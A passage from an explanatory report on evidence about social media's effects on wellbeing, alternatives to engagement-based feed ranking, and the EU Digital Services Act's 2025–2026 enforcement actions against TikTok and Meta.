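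To test self-control, they gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. When time ran out, the phone blocked the app, and in most cases the user could not immediately override it. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. The average participant was willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they were already using their phone exactly as much as they wanted.

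The researchers then used an economic model to estimate that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, if people had no self-control problems. This is larger than the 22-minute fall they observed because, in the model, using less now weakens the habit and so reduces use later. The 31% is therefore partly measured and partly predicted. It also includes time in web browsers, which people use for much besides social media.

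The effect again varies widely between participants. In *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Most participants thought their smartphone made their life better, while 19% thought it made their life worse.

People paid to cut down improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an overall measure of wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. An app can apparently waste people's time without making them miserable, at least over a few weeks. The guided setup probably made the limits more effective than an option buried in a settings menu would be. The experiment also took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before short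 videos had spread to every large platform.

People can overuse a platform and still benefit greatly from it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, and cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans. Estimates of a platform's value depend on how much a person would need to be paid to leave it while everyone else stays.

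### Users who would pay to be rid of a platform

A student may keep Instagram only because everyone else has it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of TikTok or Instagram to put a price on three ways of going without the app for four weeks:

| Who leaves | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
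|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Want to be paid $55 | Want to be paid $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have also offered other participants money to leave | Want to be paid $39 | Want to be paid $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers could pick one of the offers and carry it out. The campus-wide shutdown would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and students in the Instagram study estimated the chance of that at about 45%.

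Together, the first and third answers explain why people stay on the app. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, being on TikTok is worth −$24, because they would pay $24 to be rid of it. But they would need to be paid $55 to leave on their own, so being the only one without it is worth $55 less, or −$79. They would prefer that TikTok didn't exist, but since it does, they are better off using it.

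This is a serious problem for the argument from revealed preference. These students need not be weak-willed or mistaken, because each makes a sensible choice given what the others do. The company still records a satisfied user. Among users, 60% of those on TikTok and 46% of those on Instagram would pay something for the shutdown. Users who wished an app didn't exist most often said they stayed on it for fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, reports that non-users were even keener on a shutdown, with 83% willing to pay to close TikTok on campus and 56% to close Instagram.

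The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students disliked technology companies or were tired of seeing their friends on their phones. People wanted the map apps to stay, which makes a general hostility to technology unlikely but doesn't rule out a particular distaste for TikTok.

The exact shares are less certain than the main idea. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually tired of social media. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for a month's shutdown. For Instagram, more users preferred a world without it (57%) than would pay for a shutdown. A shared month off is a smaller change than abolishing the platform, so the two questions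 may have measured different preferences.

### Surveys and official warnings about teenagers

Nearly all these experiments studied adults, while most of the public argument is about teenagers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has called social media a major cause of mental illness among teenage girls. Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, questioned that claim in *Nature* in 2024. Both sides have had to rely mostly on surveys.

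Teenagers' mental health has clearly worsened in the places where social media's effects are most fiercely debated. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court heard that major depressive episodes among the state's young people more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. Social media use spread in the same years, but other things changed too. A report on social media by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which the court quotes, lists gun violence, climate change, parental attitudes, poverty and isolation among the proposed explanations.

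Comparing teenagers within a single year avoids that difficulty but does not show what causes the differences between them. In 2023, New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, and 25% more likely to have attempted suicide. Social media may have made them unhappy, unhappy teenagers may use it more, or something else, such as a violent home, could cause both the unhappiness and the heavier use.

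Researchers try to deal with this by adjusting for family background and other differences, or by following the same people over time. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who testified for the state, said most studies that follow people over time confirm that social media use leads to depression. Allcott and colleagues tested both methods on adults by comparing them with the more reliable results of their 2020 election experiments. Both methods produced errors in unpredictable directions, and some results had the wrong sign, so a survey that finds no link deserves as much suspicion as one that finds a strong link.

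The same caution applies to evidence of benefits. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* mentions evidence that young people who use social media in moderation have higher wellbeing than those who don't use it. Teenagers with no account may be missing out on benefits, or they may have had fewer friends to begin with. Benefits are easier to show by asking what people do on the apps. The judge in New Mexico accepted that social media helps people keep in touch with friends and family, and helps people from marginalised groups find support they may lack offline.

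The US Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health spokesperson, issued an advisory on social media and young people in 2023. It reported that up to 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and more than a third use it "almost constantly". It warned that features designed to maximise engagement, including notifications, autoplay and recommendation algorithms, have "the potential to encourage excessive use". A second advisory in 2026 was firmer. It stated that screen use is "most likely to harm" children when the design aims to increase use, and gave algorithmic feeds as an example.

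These advisories are meant to draw attention to urgent problems, so they can reasonably be issued before there is proof. Some of the findings they cite are weak evidence of causation. The 2026 advisory reports, for example, that students who often use social media have poorer diets and use more tobacco. Social media is unlikely to be responsible for all of that, and the finding suggests that heavy users differ from other students in many ways.

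### How many cases are due to social media?

New Mexico's expert Zachary Ward, a specialist in computational decision science and health science, estimated that one in ten of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds has a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one concern, he put that share at 21%. The share was 26% for symptoms of depression, 15% for sleeping less than eight hours, and 40% for disordered eating among middle school pupils.

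Epidemiologists call such a share an attributable fraction. The usual formula is:

F = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

Here p is the share of people exposed to the suspected cause. R, the risk ratio, is how many times more common the problem is among exposed people than it would have been without the exposure.

The judgment doesn't give Ward's inputs, but invented ones show how the calculation works. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 children use social media heavily and that 58% of them have a mental health concern, compared with 38% of the other 500. Then 290 + 190 = 480 children have a concern. If 38% of the heavy users would have had a concern anyway, social media caused 100 of their 290 cases, which is 10% of all the children and 21% of the 480. The formula also gives 21%, with p at 0.5 and R at 58/38, or about 1.53.

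The calculation assumes that social media caused the whole 20-point gap, which is difficult to establish. If half of the gap exists because unhappy children turn to their phones, social media would have caused only 50 cases, and the fraction would fall to 10%. Ward adjusted for other differences between children, but only those recorded in the state's survey. Ward also drew on medical studies with strong designs.

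The attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%, so a fraction of 21% for one cause doesn't limit all the others combined to 79%. If a girl became depressed only because she faced both cruelty at home and bullying on Instagram, removing either would have prevented her depression, so she counts towards the fraction for each.

A rough calculation places all children on a single scale of distress and counts the worst-off 48% as having a concern. To reduce that share to 38%, everyone's distress would have to fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is more than twice the improvement among young women who left Instagram and about four times the average improvement from leaving Facebook. Ward was estimating the effect of all social media on children, while the experiments removed one app from adults for a few weeks, so the difference doesn't refute Ward.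 But the experiments give little support for a number as high as 21%.

#### The objections and the judge's answer

Three of Meta's experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, told the court that research had not settled the question of harm. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis. The judgment doesn't set out his criticisms, but the judge found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and Ward's analysis more thorough.

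The judge also preferred Ward's conclusions because they agreed with the other evidence. Twenge had reached a similar view from the research literature, and Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist, testified that social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30% of the children treated at one New Mexico clinic. The judge thought Steinberg, Auerbach and Baiocchi had failed to consider all the relevant evidence. He also noted that none of them regularly treats patients, but that seems a poor reason to doubt them on a statistical question.

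The two sides were partly answering different questions. A scientist may want to rule out every other explanation before calling something a cause. But under New Mexico's jury instruction, which the judge used as a guide, a cause need not be the only explanation and may work in combination with others. Steinberg and the judge could therefore both be right, one about the science and the other about the law.

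The ruling doesn't depend on the 21% either. The judge wrote that even without such percentages, it was highly probable that Meta's methods of raising engagement would increase anxiety, depression and sleep deprivation among teenagers.

### The whole product and its ranking

Ward's figures cover social media in general, so they do not measure the harm done by Meta. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey that the court cites, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, compared with 57% for TikTok and 50% for Instagram.

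The figures are even weaker evidence about the objective of any company's feed. A teenager who spends the night on Instagram may be watching recommended videos, arguing with a classmate by private message or checking who liked her photo. If she deletes the app, she loses all of these at once, so an improvement in her mood could come from losing any of them, or from more sleep.

Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, when it had no news feed for an algorithm to rank. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), whose work Allcott and colleagues discuss, used the staggered dates to compare students who already had access with students who did not. They estimated that access to Facebook worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, somewhat more than leaving it improved people's emotional state in 2020.

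## What happens when the objective is changed

Early recommender systems asked people for their opinions, as Netflix did with star ratings. But few people rate everything they read or watch, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts. Companies are now using opinions in their rankings again, because a model can learn from a few answers and predict the rest.

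*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and outside researchers. It concludes that ranking by engagement makes people more likely to come back, and that adding other signals can increase retention further.

### Asking people about single posts

Platforms usually show a one-question survey beside a small random sample of posts. Engineers train a model on the answers to predict how any user would answer it for any post, and add that prediction to the formula that scores posts.

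In the earlier example, with weights of 1 on likes and 10 on replies, a friend's photo of her restored boat (post A) scored 0.50 and a stranger's attack on cyclists (post B) scored 1.05. Suppose the model also predicts a 60% chance that the user would call A worth their time and a 20% chance for B. With a weight of w on that prediction, the scores are:

- A: 0.50 + 0.60w
- B: 1.05 + 0.20w

Both posts score 1.325 when the weight w is 1.375, and A ranks above B at any higher weight. At a weight of 1, B scores 1.25 and A scores 1.10. At a weight of 2, A scores 1.70 and B scores 1.45.

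Real predictions are closer together. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Most predictions from a model this weak will be close to the average. If it predicted 45% for A and 35% for B, w would have to exceed 5.5 to rank A first.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, describe a more cautious formula that Meta tested on a video feed. The survey asks how likely people are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". If p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, the formula changes a post's ordinary score in only two cases:

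- If p is above 0.76, the post gains a fixed boost.
- If p is below 0.38, the post loses β × (0.38 − p), where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose.

If the 60% and 20% above were predicted answers to this question, A would gain nothing and B would lose at most 0.18. B would still rank higher, with a score of at least 0.87 to A's 0.50. Meta's ordinary scores may use a different scale, so the real effect could be larger, but engagement predictions still largely determine the ranking.

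Two other recent systems use different survey questions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking viewers whether a video matches their interests. When Meta's older rules had identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised that to 63.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that asks viewers whether they are satisfied. A separate part of the model learns from the answers, so that the far more numerous records of clicks and viewing don't outweigh them.

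Live tests of all three systems found gains for users and for the companies:

| Survey question | Length of test | Users' feedback | Use of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this video match your interests? (Facebook Reels) | Not stated | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.8% | Engagement up 5.2% |
| Are you satisfied with this video? (Kuaishou) | 7 days | "Satisfied" up 0.5–0.9%, "dissatisfied" down 0.7–1.1% | Time in the app up 0.3–0.4% |
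| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? (Meta) | 14 days | "Not interested" down 2.6%, reported content down 1.4% | Visits per user up 0.03% |

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improved retention. These tests provide some, though only over short periods. The evidence also comes from companies' accounts of successful projects, and a change that pleased users but lost the company money would be less likely to be launched or published in a journal.

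The wording of the question matters too. Bakhshi and colleagues found that users' answers about how likely they were to return raised the accuracy of next-day use predictions from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether a video was worth the user's time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference. The question about returning is therefore the most useful of the three to a company that wants people back the next day. But someone who can't stop watching videos about feuds could truthfully answer "very likely" and still wish to stop.

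### Quality ratings

A post's quality rating is the same for every user, unlike a survey prediction, which varies by user. Typically, paid raters judge a sample of posts, and software trained on their judgements rates the rest. Pinterest uses both in-app surveys and quality labels, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, says this is because ranking can otherwise promote the "car crash we can't look away from", Social Media Today reports.

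Ranking by quality often reduces engagement at first. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case in which YouTube began ranking sensational, tabloid-like videos lower. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by 0.5%, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that kept the old ranking.

Facebook ran the opposite experiment by removing some quality terms from the formula for a random group of users. The most important were the terms against clickbait and websites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Anyone who judged either experiment by its first few weeks would have made the wrong choice, even from the company's point of view.

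In both cases, the company's interests turned out to match its users', and the company only had to wait to find out. Neither case shows what a company would do if higher quality permanently lowered its revenue.

### Ranking for return visits

A company can also train its system to bring people back. In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest's engineers describe a ranking that favours posts people are likely to save and look at again. They tested it for two months on about 12 million users, with a comparison group of the same size, and the number of active users rose by about 0.1%.

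*Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a YouTube system that scores each video by multiplying the chance that the viewer clicks on it, as opposed to leaving, by the difference in value between those two outcomes. A video that attracts clicks but leads to little further viewing of value therefore scores low. In a live test, the system beat a simplified version of itself by 0.12% on YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction.

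Retention is a better objective than clicks if people leave services that disappoint them. But it still measures behaviour. The students who would pay to have TikTok removed from their whole campus keep using it, and a system optimised for retention would count their continued use as a success.

Companies face the same choice between short-term and long-term use when they send notifications, as Facebook's year-long test showed. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) suggests that extra notifications can eventually lower engagement because repetitive ones feel like spam and people switch them off. The company can then no longer send them useful ones.

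Meta (2022) describes how Instagram began to send fewer notifications to very active users, who were likely to see the posts anyway, and reports that their experience improved. Starting with these users risked little usage, because they needed little prompting to open the app. The result is less useful for deciding how to treat someone who would open Instagram half as often without reminders and be happier.

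### Approval from opposed groups

Bridging systems favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose one post pleases 60% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans, and another pleases 30% of each. With equal numbers in each party, ranking by average approval puts the first post ahead, by 32% to 30%. Ranking each post by its lower approval rate across the two parties puts the second ahead, by 30% to 4%.

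X uses a related method to choose which Community Notes, which are user-written corrections, appear under posts. A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments which drew reactions from a politically mixed audience were of much higher quality than those popular with only one side.

The five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge included two kinds of bridging. One used a language model to judge whether both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a political post valuable, interesting and engaging. On its own, it had no significant effect on polarization, and it reduced time spent on X. The other kind promoted compassion and reasoning. The version that also demoted insults and outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, without a significant decline in people's reported experiences.

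Adding reliable news had a similar effect on polarization (0.044 standard deviations) but made people's experiences worse by 0.068 standard deviations. Across all five rankings, participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Their trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but their support for political violence did not change significantly.

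Bridging also has a drawback that none of these measures would detect. An accurate report of one party's corruption may please only the other party's supporters, so a system that rewards approval from both sides could rank it so low that few people see it.

### Instructions from the user

A platform could let users say what they want in their feeds instead of guessing. A language model can read an instruction such as "more woodworking, fewer feuds", rate how well each candidate post fits it, and pass the ratings to the score formula. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a research system that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. The Conversation (2025) reports that X and Bluesky are moving toward this, and Facebook and Instagram already accept written instructions.

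The main difficulty is that few people change their settings. Most platforms at the workshop said only a few percent of users adjusted their feeds by any means other than following accounts. Participants hoped that language models would help, but doubted that people who rarely use the existing controls would write sentences to describe what they want.

People may keep a default setting that few of them would have turned on themselves. A 2021 Meta document about hiding like counts, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, reported that 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A company that offers a calmer feed as an option can therefore be fairly sure that almost everyone will stay on the old one.

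Even rare instructions can improve everyone's feed if a model learns from them. In 2022, Facebook used taps on the "X" in the corner of posts to help predict which posts people would dislike. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. However, some people report or dismiss posts to hurt an opponent, so platforms limit how much any one person's feedback counts.

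### What Meta could optimise instead

Arvind Narayanan told the New Mexico First Judicial District Court that Meta's algorithms use its data to get better at whatever goal the company sets, which is currently to show engaging content. He said Meta could choose educational goals or give safety and wellbeing more weight in the ranking. It could also ask users more often what they value, rely less on their impulses, and measure value over the long run instead of in very short experiments. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), which Narayanan co-wrote, similarly recommends using surveys and stated preferences to find out what people value over the long term.

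The trials support Narayanan's suggestion of asking users more often, though answers are scarce. Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Asking much more often would annoy people. Random sampling makes surveys hard for an organised group to flood, but creators could learn which kinds of post the model expects people to approve of and imitate them.

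Facebook's two-year experiment shows that long-run value can be measured. Using such experiments to set a whole ranking formula is much harder, because a feed may have hundreds of weights and each combination would need its own large, slow test. Past data are quicker to use but can mislead, because people who comment a lot, for example, differ from other users in ways that also affect whether they return.

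Optimising for wellbeing may be the hardest of Narayanan's suggestions. Changes to ranking have usually moved broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which gives a system very little to learn from. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general wellbeing between those with the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months.

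Narrow goals are more practical than broad ones. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising general wellbeing was quite difficult. A company could also aim to reduce teenagers' late-night use, which Meta already measures.

Someone also has to choose which values a feed should promote. No survey model can settle whether a feed should educate people, and even a survey reflects its author's choices. People answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The company could then demote posts it already distrusted and cite users' opinions as the reason. Ranking by engagement also requires choosing values, but it is easier to present as neutral.

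A company that changes its objective when its rivals don't may lose users to them. The risk depends on the change. Moving users to chronological feeds in 2020 cut their time on Facebook by 20%, while the survey-based rankings led to no measured drop in use. Writers who have worked for years at large platforms argue in Lawfare that companies already look beyond engagement, because a service that neglects its users' experience won't last.

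That argument is strongest for changes that pay for themselves within a year or two. It is weaker for a change that would let teenagers sleep and permanently reduce their time on the app, since a rival could take some of that time. The New Mexico judge took this problem into account, writing that the remedy should not make Meta's platforms "non-competitive or unfeasible". A rule that applied to every large platform would reduce the disadvantage of changing first.

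## The EU's Digital Services Act and its enforcement

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets common rules for large platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "very large", which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

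### Disclosure and the non-profiled feed

Platforms that use recommender systems have to list the systems' "main parameters" in their terms and conditions. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, these include the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees, and the reasons for their relative importance. The text doesn't mention weights, so a company could apparently disclose that it predicts likes and replies without revealing that a reply counts ten times as much as a like.

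Very large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* includes very large search engines in this duty. A feed in order of posting or a list of the most popular videos in a country would qualify. If a platform offers several options, it must let people switch between them easily within the feed, but it can keep the profiled feed as the default.

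Few people are likely to switch. The DSA doesn't require companies to publish how many do, but fewer than 1% of people turned on Meta's option to hide like counts, and few use other optional feed settings.

Companies can also make switching tedious. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen one not based on profiling. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case.

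The non-profiled option also does little to encourage platforms to choose a better objective for their feeds. A feed that ranks posts by whether each user would probably call them worth their time still relies on profiling, because it predicts personal preferences. The law therefore guarantees users an alternative to personalised ranking, but does not require platforms to offer a choice of personalised rankings with different aims.

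### Rules for advertisements

Platforms may not show ads based on profiling to anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. They don't have to collect extra data to check a user's age, so a 14-year-old who gave a false age may still get profiled ads. Platforms also may not show users of any age ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, which EU law defines as including data about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation.

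Debt is not on that list, so an ad system may still infer who is behind on their bills and show them ads for high-interest loans. Eating disorders are a health matter, but it is less clear whether a model uses health data if it has only learned that people who watch certain videos click on diet ads.

Very large services must also keep a public, searchable archive of ads while they run and for a year afterwards. Each entry gives the ad, the advertiser, who paid, the dates, the audience the advertiser chose and the number of people reached. The law doesn't require a breakdown by sex or ethnicity of the people who saw the ad, so the archive might not show the kind of skewed delivery that auditors found on Facebook. The archive also omits paid promotion that creators don't declare, which made up more than half of the ads in one audit of TikTok.

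The archive is also of limited use for studying scams, because when a platform removes an ad as illegal or against its rules, it must replace the ad's content and the advertiser's name in the archive with the reasons for the removal.

The Commission has enforced the archive rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly because X's archive lacked basic information such as the content of ads and who had paid for them. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission closed a case about TikTok's advertising transparency the same month, after the company made binding commitments. Such commitments end a case without a decision that the company broke the law, but breaking them can lead to the same fines as breaking the law.

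In September 2025, the Commission requested information from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Booking about how they deal with financial fraud, without accusing them of wrongdoing. The DSA requires platforms to check a trader's identity only if consumers can buy from traders on the platform, but many scam ads send people to another website. This gap matters because Meta decided to verify all its advertisers only where the law required it.

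### Risk assessments

The Act's duties on risk are the ones that bear most directly on ranking. Once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, a very large service must assess the "systemic risks" that its design creates. These include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". The company must consider how its recommender and advertising systems contribute to these risks, then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them. An independent auditor, paid by the company, checks its compliance every year. The company must publish both the assessment and the audit, but can remove confidential passages.

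*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok carried out this duty in 2025. TikTok acknowledged that seeing many similar videos can harm wellbeing even if each one follows the platform's rules. But it gave a single set of ratings to a category that also covered extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, so a reader can't tell how much of the risk it attributes to repeated recommendations. It rated the severity of the category's risks as "medium-high", their probability as "likely", and the risk remaining after its safeguards as "medium".

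TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to prevent runs of similar videos on certain themes. The company doesn't disclose how many similar videos it allows. To support its "medium" rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, so the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works.

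The Commission has found that Meta's assessment of Facebook and Instagram has a similar weakness to TikTok's. Meta's assessment did not consider features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Instagram and Facebook’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026).

### Researchers' right to data

Independent researchers who study systemic risks can ask a very large platform for data that is already public on its service, in real time where that is technically possible. To get internal data, they must belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator, which can then require the platform to provide access. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, and the regulator decides whether to make them. The platform can ask only because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would endanger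 security or trade secrets.

This right could improve on both sock puppets and donated records, since researchers could study what real teenagers saw without depending on volunteers. But it doesn't allow them to assign people at random to different feeds, so they would still struggle to separate a feed's effects from its users' habits.

The Commission's fine on X was also for obstructing the collection of public data, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the rules on access to such data.

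The Commission can inspect a company's premises, obtain internal documents, and require explanations of how the company designs and tests its algorithms. In principle, these powers give it access to A/B test results that companies don't publish.

### What a breach can cost

Before the Commission decides that a company has broken the DSA, it must send the company preliminary findings that explain the changes it wants. The company can then inspect the evidence and reply. In a final decision, the Commission can order changes and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

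Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts the maximum fine for Meta at about $12 billion, based on 2025 turnover of roughly $201 billion. That is 22 days' revenue, and 12 times the highest fine that Meta's staff expected over scam ads. If Meta then ignored an order to change its service, the Commission could charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about $27.5 million, for each day of delay. At that rate, obeying would be cheaper unless the changes cost Meta more than 5% of its worldwide revenue.

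### TikTok's addictive design, February 2026

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design is addictive. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system as addictive features. The Commission thinks constantly "rewarding" users with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode". It also found that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night.

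The Commission based these views on TikTok's internal data and documents, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. Crowell & Moring's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that TikTok is "by far" the most used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU, and that 7% of 12- to 15-year-olds spend four to five hours a day on it. These figures show heavy use but not how much of it the listed features cause, since a platform that is popular with teenagers during the day will probably also be popular after midnight.

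The criticism of TikTok's safeguards is better supported. The Commission considers the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and TikTok's own test of a 60-minute prompt reduced teenagers' use by only a minute and a half a day. The Commission also thinks parental controls require too much time and skill from parents.

The European Commission wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Isola told Stokel-Walker that earlier cases had taken a year or more after preliminary findings, and TikTok's was still open in November.

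### Facebook and Instagram, July 2026

The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta on 10 July 2026, after an investigation that began in May 2024. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists the same four kinds of feature as in the TikTok case. The main evidence it describes is that Meta's risk assessment was inadequate.

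According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real screen-time breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Meta can now contest the findings before any decision, a stage that PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach* (2026) calls a defence phase. It has answered similar claims in American courts by pointing to its existing safeguards.

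The legal basis for these demands is open to dispute. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the DSA neither defines nor explicitly prohibits addictive design, so the Commission has to rely on the general duties to assess and reduce risk. The firm also asks whether the Commission may force a redesign whose first effect could be to destroy a platform's value to creators and advertisers. A post on Verfassungsblog calls the legal basis "contestable" and argues that the decision is better understood as strategic and symbolic.

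The Commission can reasonably answer part of this objection by pointing out that the DSA expressly lists changes to a service's design and recommender system among the possible ways to reduce risk. But such measures must be proportionate, and a court may want evidence that infinite scroll or autoplay does enough harm to justify the change. The experiments in which people left Facebook or Instagram found small average benefits and didn't test either feature separately.

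In July the European Commission also objected to how TikTok treats minors' accounts. One setting lets TikTok recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The Commission wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos through the For You feed and, by default, to show posts from minors' "public" accounts only to people the minor has accepted. These changes would address a danger that Meta's staff recorded in 2019, when Instagram was recommending teenagers' accounts to adults who groomed children.

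### TikTok's "rabbit holes", November 2026

In the third finding, on 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily concluded that TikTok had neither adequately assessed the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed nor taken effective measures against it. As the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains, the more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

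In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and specialists in how such systems are built. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials argued that such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition, and stressed that they weren't asking TikTok to remove anything.

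Officials said that dispersion doesn't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. They kept their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the results. But audits by Amnesty International and by Jamie and colleagues also found that lingering on videos about mental health soon filled much of the feed with similar videos. Harm from such a feed is harder to establish than the repetition, because nobody has randomly assigned vulnerable teenagers to it.

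TikTok may hold useful evidence on this point. Martin cites an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death can't show whether the changes would have helped him, but comparing the control group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition, and might also show whether people used the app less.

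The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok can now examine the file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before any decision.

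This was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok under the DSA. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) complains that the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences and that the Commission could already intervene. The DSA allows the Commission to issue temporary orders before a final decision, but only if a breach is apparent and users face an urgent risk of serious damage.

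### Do the duties reach the objective?

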